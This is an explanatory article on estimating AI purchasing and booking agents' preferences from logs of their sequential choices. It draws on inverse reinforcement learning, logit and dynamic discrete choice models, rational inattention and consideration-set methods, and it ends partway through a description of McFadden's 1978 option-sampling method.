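# Inferring the preferences of AI agents from sequential choices among very many options

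## What is inferred, and from what record

Preference inference means estimating, from observed choices, the trade-offs that would explain them. Economists apply it to shoppers, workers and firms, and machine-learning researchers apply it to drivers, pilots and other experts whose skills they want a machine to learn. Its application to AI agents is newer. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching, comparing options, calling other software, and eventually committing its user's money or time. Users seldom specify how to weigh a lower price against a better product. The agent still has to weigh them, and an auditor who needs to know how it does so has to estimate this from what the agent does.

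The differences between agents can be large. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 language models the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks, drawn from 179 real properties in New York City. One model's bookings averaged $247 a night and another's $393, although nothing in the request favoured cheap rooms or good ones. These were single choices between two or three listed hotels, with a smaller check on lists of five, and Kireyev did not test agents that use tools or work over several turns. Even so, the result explains why an auditor would study the agent as well as its user. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) argues more generally that agents reflect their users' preferences imperfectly, and that the agents' choices make up market demand.

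### The record

The auditor works from a log. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes its usual form as a fixed list of entries, each containing a situation, the action the decision-maker took, and the situation that followed. The log contains no rewards. For instance, a health economist sees which treatments physicians chose but not how they weighed risk against benefit. A marketing analyst sees which coupons customers redeemed and has to infer their preferences before predicting how they will respond to a new offer.

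The log for an AI agent should also include the options the agent saw, in the order it saw them. Kireyev ran every task twice, swapping the options the second time, and found that five of the 28 models chose the hotel listed earlier 88 to 100 per cent of the time, more or less regardless of what it offered. If a shop listed its cheapest goods first, a log of purchases alone would make such a model appear to prefer low prices.

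The log should also include the wording of the request. When Kireyev had models reason in free text before answering, Phi-4 Mini's implied willingness to pay for an extra point of review score fell from $1,020 to $147.

### A purchasing agent and its 760,099 baskets

For example, a purchasing agent might stock an office from a catalogue of 40 items. It can add up to five different items to a basket, one at a time, and then it checks out.

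At each step the agent is in some *state*, the summary of the situation on which its next choice depends. Here the state consists of the request, the basket so far, the money left and the current prices. The agent then takes an *action*, either adding an item or checking out. The *option set* is everything it could have done at that step, and it has 41 members at the first step. The next state depends partly on the action, since adding an item changes the basket, and partly on chance, since the supplier may run out of toner. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, from the request to the checkout.

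The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent starts with an empty basket and a request for printing supplies, and adds paper in 60 runs out of 100, the policy gives paper a probability of about 0.6 in that state. A policy describes only behaviour. The analyst tries to recover the *reward*, r(s,a), which is the immediate worth of action a in state s.

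An agent that looks ahead will not simply take the action with the highest immediate reward. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and the machine-learning work together, define the *value function* of a policy as the expected discounted total from a state onward:

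V(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

E is the average over chance events and the agent's own randomness. A second version, Q(s,a), is the total for an agent that begins with action a. It equals the reward of that action plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

Suppose an agent is choosing between a desk lamp and a printer. The lamp has a reward of 5 and leaves a further reward of 1 to gain at the next step. The printer has a reward of only 2, but once it is in the basket, an ink cartridge has a reward of 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and nothing to gain after that, the lamp's total is 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 and the printer's is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, so the agent takes the printer. An auditor who assumed that each choice depends only on the item's own reward would wrongly conclude that the printer has a higher reward than the lamp.

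The agent has far more options over a whole order than at any one step. With a catalogue of 40 items and a limit of five per basket, there are 760,099 possible baskets, of which 658,008 contain exactly five items. With a catalogue of 1,000 items, there are over 8 trillion baskets of exactly five. A log of 10,000 orders can cover at most 1.3 per cent of the baskets from the small catalogue and practically none from the large one. Counting how often the agent bought each basket therefore won't work, because nearly every count would be zero, and a zero would not distinguish a basket the agent would refuse from one that has not come up yet.

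The usual solution is to let the reward depend on a small number of attributes. Kireyev describes each hotel by its price, star rating, review score and a few other attributes, and estimates a weight for each. Weights estimated from some hotels then apply to any other hotel described by the same attributes. For the purchasing agent, a dozen weights might replace 760,099 separate worths, provided that the attributes capture what drives its choices.

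### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

An auditor could estimate only the agent's policy, meaning which item it tends to add next. Given enough logged orders, an ordinary prediction model will learn this without assuming anything about what the agent is maximising. Machine-learning researchers call this *imitation learning*. Rawat and Rust compare it to reduced-form estimation in economics, which summarises behaviour without trying to infer preferences. A good copy of the policy may be enough as long as the prices, the catalogue and the requests stay roughly the same.

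A copy of the agent's behaviour can fail when conditions change, for example if the price of paper doubles or the catalogue grows from 40 items to 1,000. The copy was not trained on such cases, and if prices barely moved during the logging period, it could not learn how the agent responds to them. With a reward that includes a weight on price, the analyst can put in the new prices and recompute what the agent would choose. This is what Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell mean when they call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a remark quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

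Economists reached a similar view through public policy; Rawat and Rust trace the argument to Robert Lucas in 1976. They give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people would buy and trade cars under other rates. In these simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Such results depend on how accurately the preferences were estimated. A study by Todd and Wolpin, also in Rawat and Rust's survey, provides firmer support. They estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group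 would change its behaviour.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on simulated robots. They trained an expert on a known reward, then gave each method only the expert's demonstrations. When training and test conditions were the same, imitation did as well as reward recovery. On a standard benchmark with a four-legged "ant", imitation scored 1,358.7, reward recovery 1,238.6 and the expert 1,537.9.

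They then changed the environment. In one test, they shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The copied policy could not move forward and scored −58.8. A new policy, trained in the damaged body on the recovered reward, learned to crawl and scored 130.3. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the recovered reward was usable but far from perfect. In a simpler test, they moved the wall of a maze, and the copied policy headed for the old route, which the wall now blocked.

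The recovered reward carried over only because Fu and colleagues had required it to depend on the state alone. When they let it depend on actions as well, the method learned a reward for taking the old route through the maze and failed in much the same way as the copy. That restriction is hard to accept for a purchasing agent, whose reward presumably depends on which item it adds. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a successful transfer to the disabled ant with a different method, but also reports that a rerun of Fu and colleagues' method did not match its published performance.

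A reward is meant to predict behaviour in a changed world, but this depends on finding the right one, and several rewards can account for the same policy. Rawat and Rust warn that the wrong one fails in new settings just as imitation does. They give the example of a self-driving car whose reward, learned in city traffic, misleads it on country roads.

### What "preference" means here

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, uses the economists' sense of preference, in which a utility function (a rule that assigns a worth to each option) "rationalizes" a set of choices if every choice was the best affordable one according to that rule. This sense describes only how a function relates to a list of purchases, whereas in ordinary speech a preference is something its owner feels or holds. It therefore applies equally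 to a person, a firm or a radar, and radars are his main example.

The size of the numbers means little in this version, because any transformation that keeps the options in the same order implies the same choices. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly present maximising as part of the analyst's description when they write "We think of the expert as trying to maximize a reward function".

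In Kireyev's results on hotel brands, 11 of the 23 models that paid attention to the options favoured all five of the big chains over an otherwise comparable independent hotel. The number fell to seven after he allowed for neighbourhood. Kireyev concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether the remaining effect is a preference or an association between brand names and quality that the models learned from their training text, and adds that the booking goes to the chain either way. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to predict purchases, but it leaves open whether the model wants anything, and a better fit to the choices would not answer that question.

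The analyst's own choices also shape the description. A reward for being first on the list would describe the five position-bound models almost perfectly. Kireyev instead treats their habit as a failure to engage with the options and estimates no preferences for these models. This seems right for a study of taste in hotels, but it depends on what may count as a reason for choosing, which Kireyev decided rather than inferred from the log.

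Inferring preferences from choices also requires an assumption about how preferences produce behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can infer a reward from a policy without a model of this relationship, which is very complex in humans. There is no particular reason to expect it to be simple in a language model. The standard assumption is that the agent mostly chooses the better options, with some randomness, and an auditor should treat this as a hypothesis.

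### Two origins

The methods come from two fields that long developed largely separately. The older approach in economics is *revealed preference*, which is used to check whether a set of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function. Afriat's theorem (1967) gives an exact test for a finite list of prices and purchases.

In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a statistical model of choices between separate alternatives, which splits each option's worth into a part the analyst can model and a part that looks random to the analyst. One version is the logit model, where the probability of choosing an option rises with its worth according to a simple formula. In 1987 John Rust extended the approach to people who choose repeatedly and look ahead, which is called *dynamic discrete choice*.

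Machine learning took up the problem later, in 2000, when Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The problem is called *inverse* because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what natural systems are optimising. Auditing an AI agent is closer to the second use, although the agent is artificial. Two of their three algorithms required the complete policy. The third worked from a finite set of trajectories, which is all that an auditor's log provides.

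Kang has since connected the two lines of research by proving that dynamic discrete choice and a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning predict exactly the same trajectories under matching assumptions. But when an agent acts differently in what looks like the same state, economists suppose that it responded to something the analyst could not see, while machine-learning researchers suppose that it randomises. An analyst cannot distinguish these explanations using any log of states and actions. Language models often do randomise, since many systems sample their output from a probability distribution, but an incomplete log can also make behaviour look random.

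The fields also have different purposes, and so different strengths. According to Rawat and Rust, economists have concentrated on predicting responses to new circumstances, so they have worried most about whether the data identify a single reward function. Machine-learning researchers want to train machines, and have applied their methods at larger scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An auditor of AI agents needs both strengths, because the agents choose from enormous option sets and keep encountering new catalogues.

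### The order of work

An analyst first models a single step as a choice whose value includes the value of what it leads to. With 760,099 possible baskets, or even 8 trillion, the analyst then needs a way to avoid evaluating every option, either by working from a sample or by splitting one huge choice into a series of small ones. It makes sense to fit a reward only after that, either to the trajectories or, if the analyst has access to them, to the probabilities a language model assigns to its options.

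The fitting procedure will generally return a reward function even for an agent with no stable preferences, so the analyst has to test whether the choices are consistent enough to support one. Even if they are, several reward functions may explain them equally well. Distinguishing between these usually requires new observations, with prices, catalogues or tasks arranged so that each reward function predicts different choices. Finally, the analyst has to check the estimated reward function on orders not used to estimate it, preferably under conditions new to the agent.

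## Modelling a step as a choice with a future

In the lamp-and-printer example, the printer's total was 7.4 and the lamp's was 5.9, so an agent that always took the higher total would buy the printer every time. Choices in real logs are less consistent. Suppose the same state comes up 100 times and the agent buys the lamp in 18 of them. A model in which the agent strictly maximises gives each of those 18 purchases a probability of zero. As Rawat and Rust point out, such a model cannot explain why choices differ in what looks like the same state. The usual remedy is to add a random term to the worth of each option.

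### From noise to the logit model

Let the agent compare its options by Q(s,a) + ε(a) and take the highest. Q is the part the analyst models. The term ε(a) is noise, with a fresh and independent draw for every option at every step. The algebra works out neatly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ − c)).

Here σ sets the scale of the noise (its standard deviation is about 1.28σ) and c ≈ 0.577 makes the average zero.

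Kang derives the choice probabilities in two steps. The best of several options falls below x only if all of them do, so the analyst multiplies their individual probabilities of falling below x. Each probability is a double exponential, so multiplying them adds the inner exponentials and gives another Gumbel distribution with the same σ. Its mean is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), summed over all the options.

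To find how often option a wins, the analyst then only has to compare it with the best of the rest, which is also a Gumbel variable. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of the same scale follows the logistic curve, and this gives

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), summing over every option b.

This is the *logit model*, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. With σ = 1, the agent buys the printer 82 per cent of the time. With σ = 10 it does so 54 per cent of the time, and with σ = 0.1 almost always. Doubling every Q along with σ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so analysts often set σ to 1 and measure rewards in units of noise. Krishnamurthy notes that developers use the same model, under the name Bradley–Terry, when they fine-tune language models on human feedback.

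Analysts assume a Gumbel distribution mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust say that normally distributed noise would be just as natural but yields no such formula, so an analyst would need considerable computation to approximate the probabilities. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, add that independent noise produces the logit model only if it is Gumbel, and that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should have that distribution.

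### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Dividing one choice probability by another cancels the sum:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]/σ).

No third option appears in this ratio, so the odds between paper and toner are the same whether the catalogue holds 40 items or 1,000, as long as the Q-values of paper and toner don't change. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce assumed this property and derived the logit formula from it.

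The property is very useful with huge option sets, but it can lead to implausible predictions. Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection in 1960. Suppose a traveller takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and the operator adds a second bus that differs only in colour. The logit model now gives each of the three options a third, although one would expect the train to keep its half. The same problem arises with a purchasing agent whenever a supplier lists one brand of paper twice. The model assumes that the noise is independent across options, but two listings of the same paper should share whatever hidden factors make it attractive. An auditor can test whether a particular agent's choices have the property.

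### The value of a choice still to come

An agent that looks ahead also has to put a value on states it has not reached. When it gets there, it will see the noise terms and take the best option. Until then it can only work with the average of that best option, which the derivation above has already supplied:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ).

This is the *log-sum*, the value of facing a whole option set. Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, substituting it in gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

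V(s) = σ log Σ exp([r(s,a) + γ E V(s')]/σ).

Here s' is the next state. V now includes both the rewards and the noise terms of the options the agent will take. The equation is "soft" because the log-sum is a smoothed maximum. Kang shows that the log-sum lies between the highest Q and the highest Q plus σ times the logarithm of the number of options. As σ shrinks to zero, the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, which takes the plain maximum.

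V appears on both sides, but it is easy to solve for in a small problem. The analyst puts any guess for V into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1 per cent of its starting size after 44 rounds. If the task ends after a known number of steps, one pass backwards from the last step is enough.

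### A tree with two actions

A small example shows how the future affects the choice probabilities. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Action B gives a reward of 0 and leads to three final options, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Both γ and σ equal 1.

At the final step, each option that pays 1 has weight e ≈ 2.718 and the option that pays 0 has weight 1. The log-sum is log(2.718 + 2.718 + 1) = 1.862, so Q is 1.862 for B and 1 for A. The agent therefore takes B with probability e^1.862 / (e^1.862 + e^1), or 70.3 per cent.

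An analyst who treats this as an isolated choice sees odds of 2.37 to 1 in favour of B. The logarithm of 2.37 is 0.86, so the analyst concludes that B is worth 0.86 more than A, although B's immediate reward is 1 lower. The error of 1.862 equals the value of the options that B opens up. AI agents take many actions like B. Running a search or opening a second page of results usually has little value in itself, and an auditor who ignored what came next would conclude that the agent values searching for its own sake.

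An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an agent looks ahead when it doesn't. An agent that ignored the future would take B only 26.9 per cent of the time. If the analyst already knew the other payments but assumed that the agent looked ahead with γ = 1, they would estimate B's immediate reward as −1.862 instead of 0. The discount factor therefore matters a good deal, and Rawat and Rust note that analysts often treat it as known.

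The tree also shows a limit to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the operator deletes the final option worth 0, B's Q-value falls, and its share drops from 70.3 to 66.7 per cent even though A and B are still the only options at the first step. An auditor who removes an item from the whole catalogue should therefore expect the odds between other items to change at any step from which the agent could have bought the removed item later.

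### Splitting a value into its parts

Taking the logarithm of the logit formula gives a simple link between behaviour and value:

σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the *advantage*, the action's value Q minus the state's value V. It is never positive here, because V includes the benefit of choosing after seeing the noise and therefore exceeds every Q. In the tree, V at the start is log(e^1 + e^1.862) = 2.214, so the advantage of B is 1.862 − 2.214 = −0.352, which is the logarithm of B's choice probability, 0.703. An analyst who knows an agent's choice probabilities therefore knows its advantages, up to the scale σ. Rewards are harder to recover, because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows.

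The value of an action splits into immediate reward and continuation value, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E V(s'). The continuation value includes both rewards the analyst models and noise terms the analyst never sees. An agent picks an unlikely option only when that option's noise term is large. Under Gumbel noise, the noise term of a picked option averages −σ log π(a|s). In the tree, after B, the agent picks the option with reward 0 only 15.5 per cent of the time, and its noise term then averages 1.862. For each option with reward 1, the noise term averages 0.862 when the agent picks it. Reward plus noise therefore averages 1.862 whichever option the agent picks.

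Averaging these noise terms over the agent's choices gives σ times the *entropy* of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is zero when one option is certain and reaches log N when N options are equally likely. Rawat and Rust accordingly write Q as the sum of two parts:

Q_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E Σ π(a'|s') Q_r(s',a')

Q_ε(s,a) = γ E Σ π(a'|s') [−σ log π(a'|s') + Q_ε(s',a')].

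Q_r adds up the modelled rewards, and Q_ε adds up the future noise terms. Once the analyst has estimated the policy and how states follow one another, they can find both by solving linear equations, which greatly reduces the computation needed for estimation.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Expected later reward | 0 | 0.845 |
| Expected later noise terms (entropy) | 0 | 1.017 |
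| Q | 1 | 1.862 |
| Advantage | −1.214 | −0.352 |
| Probability | 29.7% | 70.3% |

Counting only modelled rewards, A is worth more than B (1 versus 0.845). The agent favours B only because of the 1.017 from noise, so the prediction depends heavily on whether that term represents anything real.

### Why the log-sum rises with every option

With γ = 1 and no chance events, the probability of a path through the tree is proportional to exp(total reward/σ). Of the four paths, three have a total reward of 1 and a probability of 29.7 per cent each. The fourth, which goes through B, has a total reward of 0 and a probability of 10.9 per cent. The probability of action B is the sum of the probabilities of its three paths, and the probability of A is that of its single path.

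Adding even a poor option to a later step therefore always raises the value of reaching that step. Without the final option that pays 0, B's continuation would be worth 1.693 instead of 1.862. Adding that option lowers the expected later reward from 1 to 0.845, but it raises the entropy by more than that. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, explain that each new item gives the agent another chance of a good draw and has no downside.

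This is reasonable if the noise represents real differences between options that the agent will learn about in time. A buyer who does not yet know which printer will suit the office gains from having several to look at. The effect becomes too large when the options are near-copies or very numerous. If B led to twenty options that all had a reward of 0, its continuation value would still be log 20 = 3.0, and the agent would choose B over a certain reward of 1 in 88 per cent of cases. If checking out and every available item had the same Q-value, an agent with a 40-item catalogue would check out at a given step 2.4 per cent of the time, and one with a 1,000-item catalogue 0.1 per cent of the time. An analyst fitting the model to an agent that checks out at a normal rate would have to give checking out an implausibly high reward to compensate.

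Fudenberg and Strzalecki's correction subtracts κ log N from the value of a later set of N options, where κ is a parameter they call choice aversion. Setting κ = 0 gives the ordinary log-sum. With κ = 1, the agent gains from a new option only if it would choose that option with probability above 1/N, where N includes the new option. In the tree, κ = 1 lowers B's continuation value to 1.862 − log 3 = 0.763, and B's probability falls from 70.3 to 44.1 per cent. A becomes the more likely choice once κ exceeds about 0.78.

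A log of isolated choices can't reveal κ, because the penalty is the same for every option on a given list. But κ does affect choices between lists. If an agent can have either a list of one item or a list of two equally good items to choose from later, it favours the longer list when κ = 0 and is indifferent when κ = 1. Fudenberg and Strzalecki also work through the example of a magazine subscription, which saves the subscriber from deciding about each issue. Leaving price aside, someone who would skip 30 per cent of single issues subscribes more often than not only if κ exceeds 0.51. An office agent faces much the same decision when it can set up a standing order for paper. These results come from axioms and worked examples, so they don't indicate what κ would be for a language model.

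### Noise hidden from the observer

The same logit formula has at least three explanations, with different implications for an AI agent. In Rust's version, the agent sees the noise terms and always takes the best option, so its choices look random only to the analyst.

On this reading, σ measures how much the log leaves out. Recording more should make the agent more predictable, and if the log were complete, the agent should always make the same choice given the same entry. Much of what an ordinary log omits about a language-model agent can be recorded, including earlier messages, the exact text of product pages and any reasoning the model writes before acting. The reasoning may differ from run to run because it is sampled at random, but once it is written, the agent's choice may follow from it fairly reliably. Whether the remaining randomness counts as hidden information then depends on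 what the auditor includes in the state.

The model also assumes that the noise is drawn independently at each step, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption made for computational reasons. An AI agent can easily violate it. For example, if an agent has a standing instruction to prefer a certain supplier and the instruction is missing from the log, it will push every choice in the run the same way, and the analyst will mistake it for the agent's own preference.

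If the hidden factors exist and are drawn anew at each step, the log-sum is a fair measure of what the agent gains from later options, and 70.3 per cent is the right prediction for B.

### A taste for randomness

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent does randomise, because at each step it receives the reward plus σ times the entropy of its policy. Kang derives the choice rule by having the agent choose probabilities q that maximise Σ q(a) Q(s,a) + σ H(q), where H is the entropy. At the best q, shifting a little probability from one option to another does not increase this objective, so Q(s,a) − σ log q(a) must be equal for all options. This makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), which is again the logit formula. The maximum value is the log-sum.

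Engineers add the bonus because some learning algorithms converge only if the agent keeps trying every action, and an agent that always takes the action that looks best stops exploring. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care how random their own policies are. Such a preference is less strange in an artificial agent, since a developer can write an entropy bonus into the training objective. In that case σ is a training setting, and a more complete log would not remove the randomness. An agent trained successfully on this objective would also seek out states like the one after B, partly for the 1.017 of entropy available there.

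Some randomness enters only when the system samples its output. The decoding temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a language model's output probabilities, can make choices look noisier without having played any part in training. An agent that did not anticipate this randomness would value B by its best final option, which is worth 1, and would have no reason to favour B over A. Rawat and Rust describe an early method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, that assumes agents value options this way. It treats randomness as error and computes Q with the plain maximum. In the tree, it predicts that the agent takes B half the time. It gives the path through A a probability of 50 per cent and each equally good path through B only 21 per cent. Rawat and Rust criticise this bias towards paths with fewer branches, but for an agent whose noise comes from the sampler, the method may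 be more accurate than the soft version.

### Costly attention

Matějka and McKay start from an agent that does not know what its options are worth and has to pay to find out. It chooses what to investigate and how thoroughly, at a cost proportional to the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured by entropy. They show that the best strategy leads to

π(a|s) = P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/σ) / Σ P⁰(b) exp(v(b)/σ).

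Here v(a) is the true value of option a, σ now measures how hard information is to acquire, and P⁰(a) is how often the agent picks a on average, before it has looked into the case at hand. If the options look alike beforehand, the P⁰ terms are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary logit model.

When they are not equal, the model behaves differently. An agent that knows two listings are the same product treats them as one, so adding the duplicate doesn't make it choose other products less often. Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular, which is impossible if the agent only adds noise to fixed values. Suppose an agent always buys from a reliable supplier because a cheaper one is usually out of stock and not worth checking. A third supplier then offers a deal that is very good or very bad, depending on whether the cheaper one is out of stock. The agent now has a reason to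 check, and sometimes it finds that the cheaper supplier has stock and buys from it.

Attention may use up measurable resources for an AI agent, since reading each product page takes a tool call and part of a token budget. If an agent expects the best results at the top of a list and reads only those, P⁰ will be high for the first few positions. An analyst who left P⁰ out would mistake this for a preference for the items that happened to be listed there. A bigger budget should make information easier to get, so that choices follow the options' true worth more closely. If the options look alike before the agent inspects them, a bigger budget should scale all the estimated weights by the same factor and leave the trade-offs between attributes unchanged. Phi-4 Mini's trade-off between price and review score changed sharply when Kireyev let it reason first, so this simple effect of easier access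 to information cannot fully explain that change.

Krishnamurthy proposes testing whether language models behave like agents of this kind, and reports that deep image classifiers often pass such tests. Passing shows only that a classifier's responses fit the model of such an agent.

Attention costs also change the value of the tree. Suppose the agent knows that B leads to payments of 1, 1 and 0 but has to find out which option gives which payment. Its expected reward from B is 0.845, and subtracting the attention cost of 0.081 leaves 0.763, which equals the log-sum with κ = 1. Fudenberg and Strzalecki make the same connection in general. Their version keeps some noise in the first choice, so the agent chooses B with probability 44.1 per cent. An agent that already knew both totals and faced only attention costs would always choose A.

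Kang's equivalence result implies that more data of the same kind cannot separate hidden noise from a taste for randomness. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that costly attention also overlaps with noise. For any one set of prior beliefs, a model of costly attention with a suitable cost of information can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds noise to fixed values. An auditor therefore has to look at how the agent was built and what it could see, or change the option sets and the agent's expectations and watch how its choices respond. Rawat and Rust add that Matějka and McKay's model covers only a single choice. Extending it to a whole task means adding the agent's changing beliefs to the state, which makes an already enormous problem larger when the agent learns about a catalogue as it shops.

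## Estimating from a sample of the options

The logit formula divides by a sum over every option the agent could have chosen. With 41 options at a step, an analyst can compute the sum directly. With hundreds of thousands of products, the calculation becomes slow because the analyst has to repeat it for every logged choice and every trial set of weights, and with 8 trillion baskets it is impossible. The analyst can instead keep a small sample of the options for each choice and correct for the missing ones. The sample has to come from the options the agent had in view, so the analyst first needs to know what those were.

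### What the agent had in view

A purchasing agent rarely chooses from a whole catalogue. It queries a search tool and gets back perhaps 20 products. It can call only the tools its developer listed for it. In a long task, the software that runs the agent may also cut or summarise older text, so a product that appeared early may no longer be in the model's context (the text it can draw on) when the agent buys. Economists use the term *consideration set* for the options that a decision-maker weighs.

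In a log of purchases, an option the agent never saw looks like one it dislikes. Suppose an agent buys a certain label printer in 5 per cent of runs. If the search tool returned the printer in every run, the log-odds of buying it rather than anything else are −2.94. But if the tool returned it in only one run out of ten, the agent bought it in half of the runs where it appeared, and the log-odds for those runs are 0.

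A log that includes the options the agent saw avoids much of this problem, but the agent's own query determined which options those were. If the agent searched for "cheap paper", every result was probably cheap, and its choice among them may hardly depend on price. An auditor who modelled only the purchase would then understate the agent's weight on price. It is safer to model the search too, as an earlier action with its own value.

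### Inferring the consideration set from repeated choices

Many logs record only the choices, not the options considered. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows that repeated choices by the same decision-maker can separate what people consider from what they like. If a few people buy a product and keep buying it, the product is probably seldom considered but well liked. If many people buy it once in a while, they probably all consider it but usually prefer something else.

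The method needs at least three choices from each decision-maker, and it assumes that the consideration set stays the same throughout and the choices are otherwise independent. With only three choices, it works only if the number of different consideration sets in the population does not exceed the number of options. With Y options, 2Y + 1 choices are enough to remove that limit, or 81 choices for a 40-item catalogue.

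Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to 47,509 American households, each with three consecutive purchases of breakfast cereal from five brand groups. They estimated that about 16 per cent of the households considered only one brand. The price coefficient was −16.11 when they assumed that every household considered all five. With estimated consideration sets, it was −5.84 for households that considered all five and −56.46 for those that considered everything except Quaker. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the standard errors don't account for mistakes in estimating the consideration sets. Computing time also rises quickly, from under a minute with five options to about six hours with ten, so an auditor with a 40-item catalogue would have to group the items first.

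A simpler approach is to treat the options an agent has chosen before as the ones it considers. *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* (Guevara, 2026) tests this on 1,000 simulated people who each considered 10 of 100 options. It measures the error in the ratio between two attribute weights, first with fixed attributes and then with attributes that changed from one choice to the next.

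| Options the analyst includes | Error, fixed attributes | Error, changing attributes |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +32% | +32% |
| The 10 actually considered | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Current choice and 5 earlier ones | +4.6% | −13% |
| Current choice and 10 earlier ones | +1.8% | −8.8% |
| Current choice and 20 earlier ones | +0.8% | −4.8% |
| Current choice and 40 earlier ones | +0.8% | −1.0% |

Including options that nobody considered caused larger errors than any of the other approaches. When attributes were fixed, even five earlier choices gave an error that Guevara could not distinguish from zero. When attributes changed, the method became reliable only with 40 earlier choices, by which point 75 per cent of the simulated people had chosen each of their ten options at least once.

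Auditors can meet the fixed-attribute condition more easily than transport researchers can, because they can rerun the same request with the same listings. However, if an agent picks the same item every time, the set contains only that item and gives no information about the agent's trade-offs. The method also recovers the ratios between weights better than their sizes. With five earlier choices, it estimated a weight whose true value was 0.5 at 0.185 on average. The reason is clearest with only one earlier choice. If an agent bought paper once and toner once under identical conditions, either order was equally likely, so the analyst learns nothing from which came last.

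### An agent that misreads the menu

Even a complete record of what the agent saw would not show how it understood the list. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an agent that first converts the menu it receives into its own reading of that menu, then picks the best option in this reading according to a fixed ranking. It may overlook some options or choose something that was never on the menu. For example, an agent asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation might recommend one from a political science journal. Kops and Tsakas compare the misreading to a retrieval step, in which a system fetches material before the model answers.

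The main restriction on the misreading is monotonicity. If a long menu includes everything on a short one, the agent's reading of the long menu must include everything in its reading of the short one. Some changes of choice therefore reveal a preference. Suppose the agent picks toner from a short list, then picks paper after the shop adds more items. The agent's reading of the short list included toner, so its reading of the longer list did too, and the agent must prefer paper to toner. Some combination of a ranking and a monotonic misreading can explain all the agent's choices if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle.

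Usually several rankings fit the observed choices. In one example with three options, the choices show that the agent ranks x above y, but z could come above both, between them or below both. An agent may therefore rank the options differently from its user even if the user agrees with every recommendation it makes.

Kops and Tsakas can recover the full ranking if they add the converse restriction, that the agent's readings of two menus are nested only when the menus themselves are. They prove that the agent can then make only one kind of mistake, a consistent relabelling, such as taking every listing of A4 paper for A3 and every listing of A3 for A4. An analyst can therefore find the relabelling by offering each option alone, and the ranking by offering options in pairs.

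Offering each option alone is also a useful check under plain monotonicity, because an agent that takes an item when it is the only one on offer must also consider it in every longer list that contains it. For a 40-item catalogue, the check needs 40 menus out of more than a trillion possible ones. But monotonicity seems doubtful for long lists, since an agent that notices a product among three may miss it among 300. Kops and Tsakas report no experiments, and their theorems assume an agent that always makes the same choice from the same menu.

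### McFadden's sampling method

Once the analyst knows which options the agent considered, the list may still be too long to use in full. The standard remedy dates from 1978 and comes from McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, where the options were all the dwellings a household might live in. The analyst takes four steps for each logged choice:

1. Keep the option i that the agent chose.
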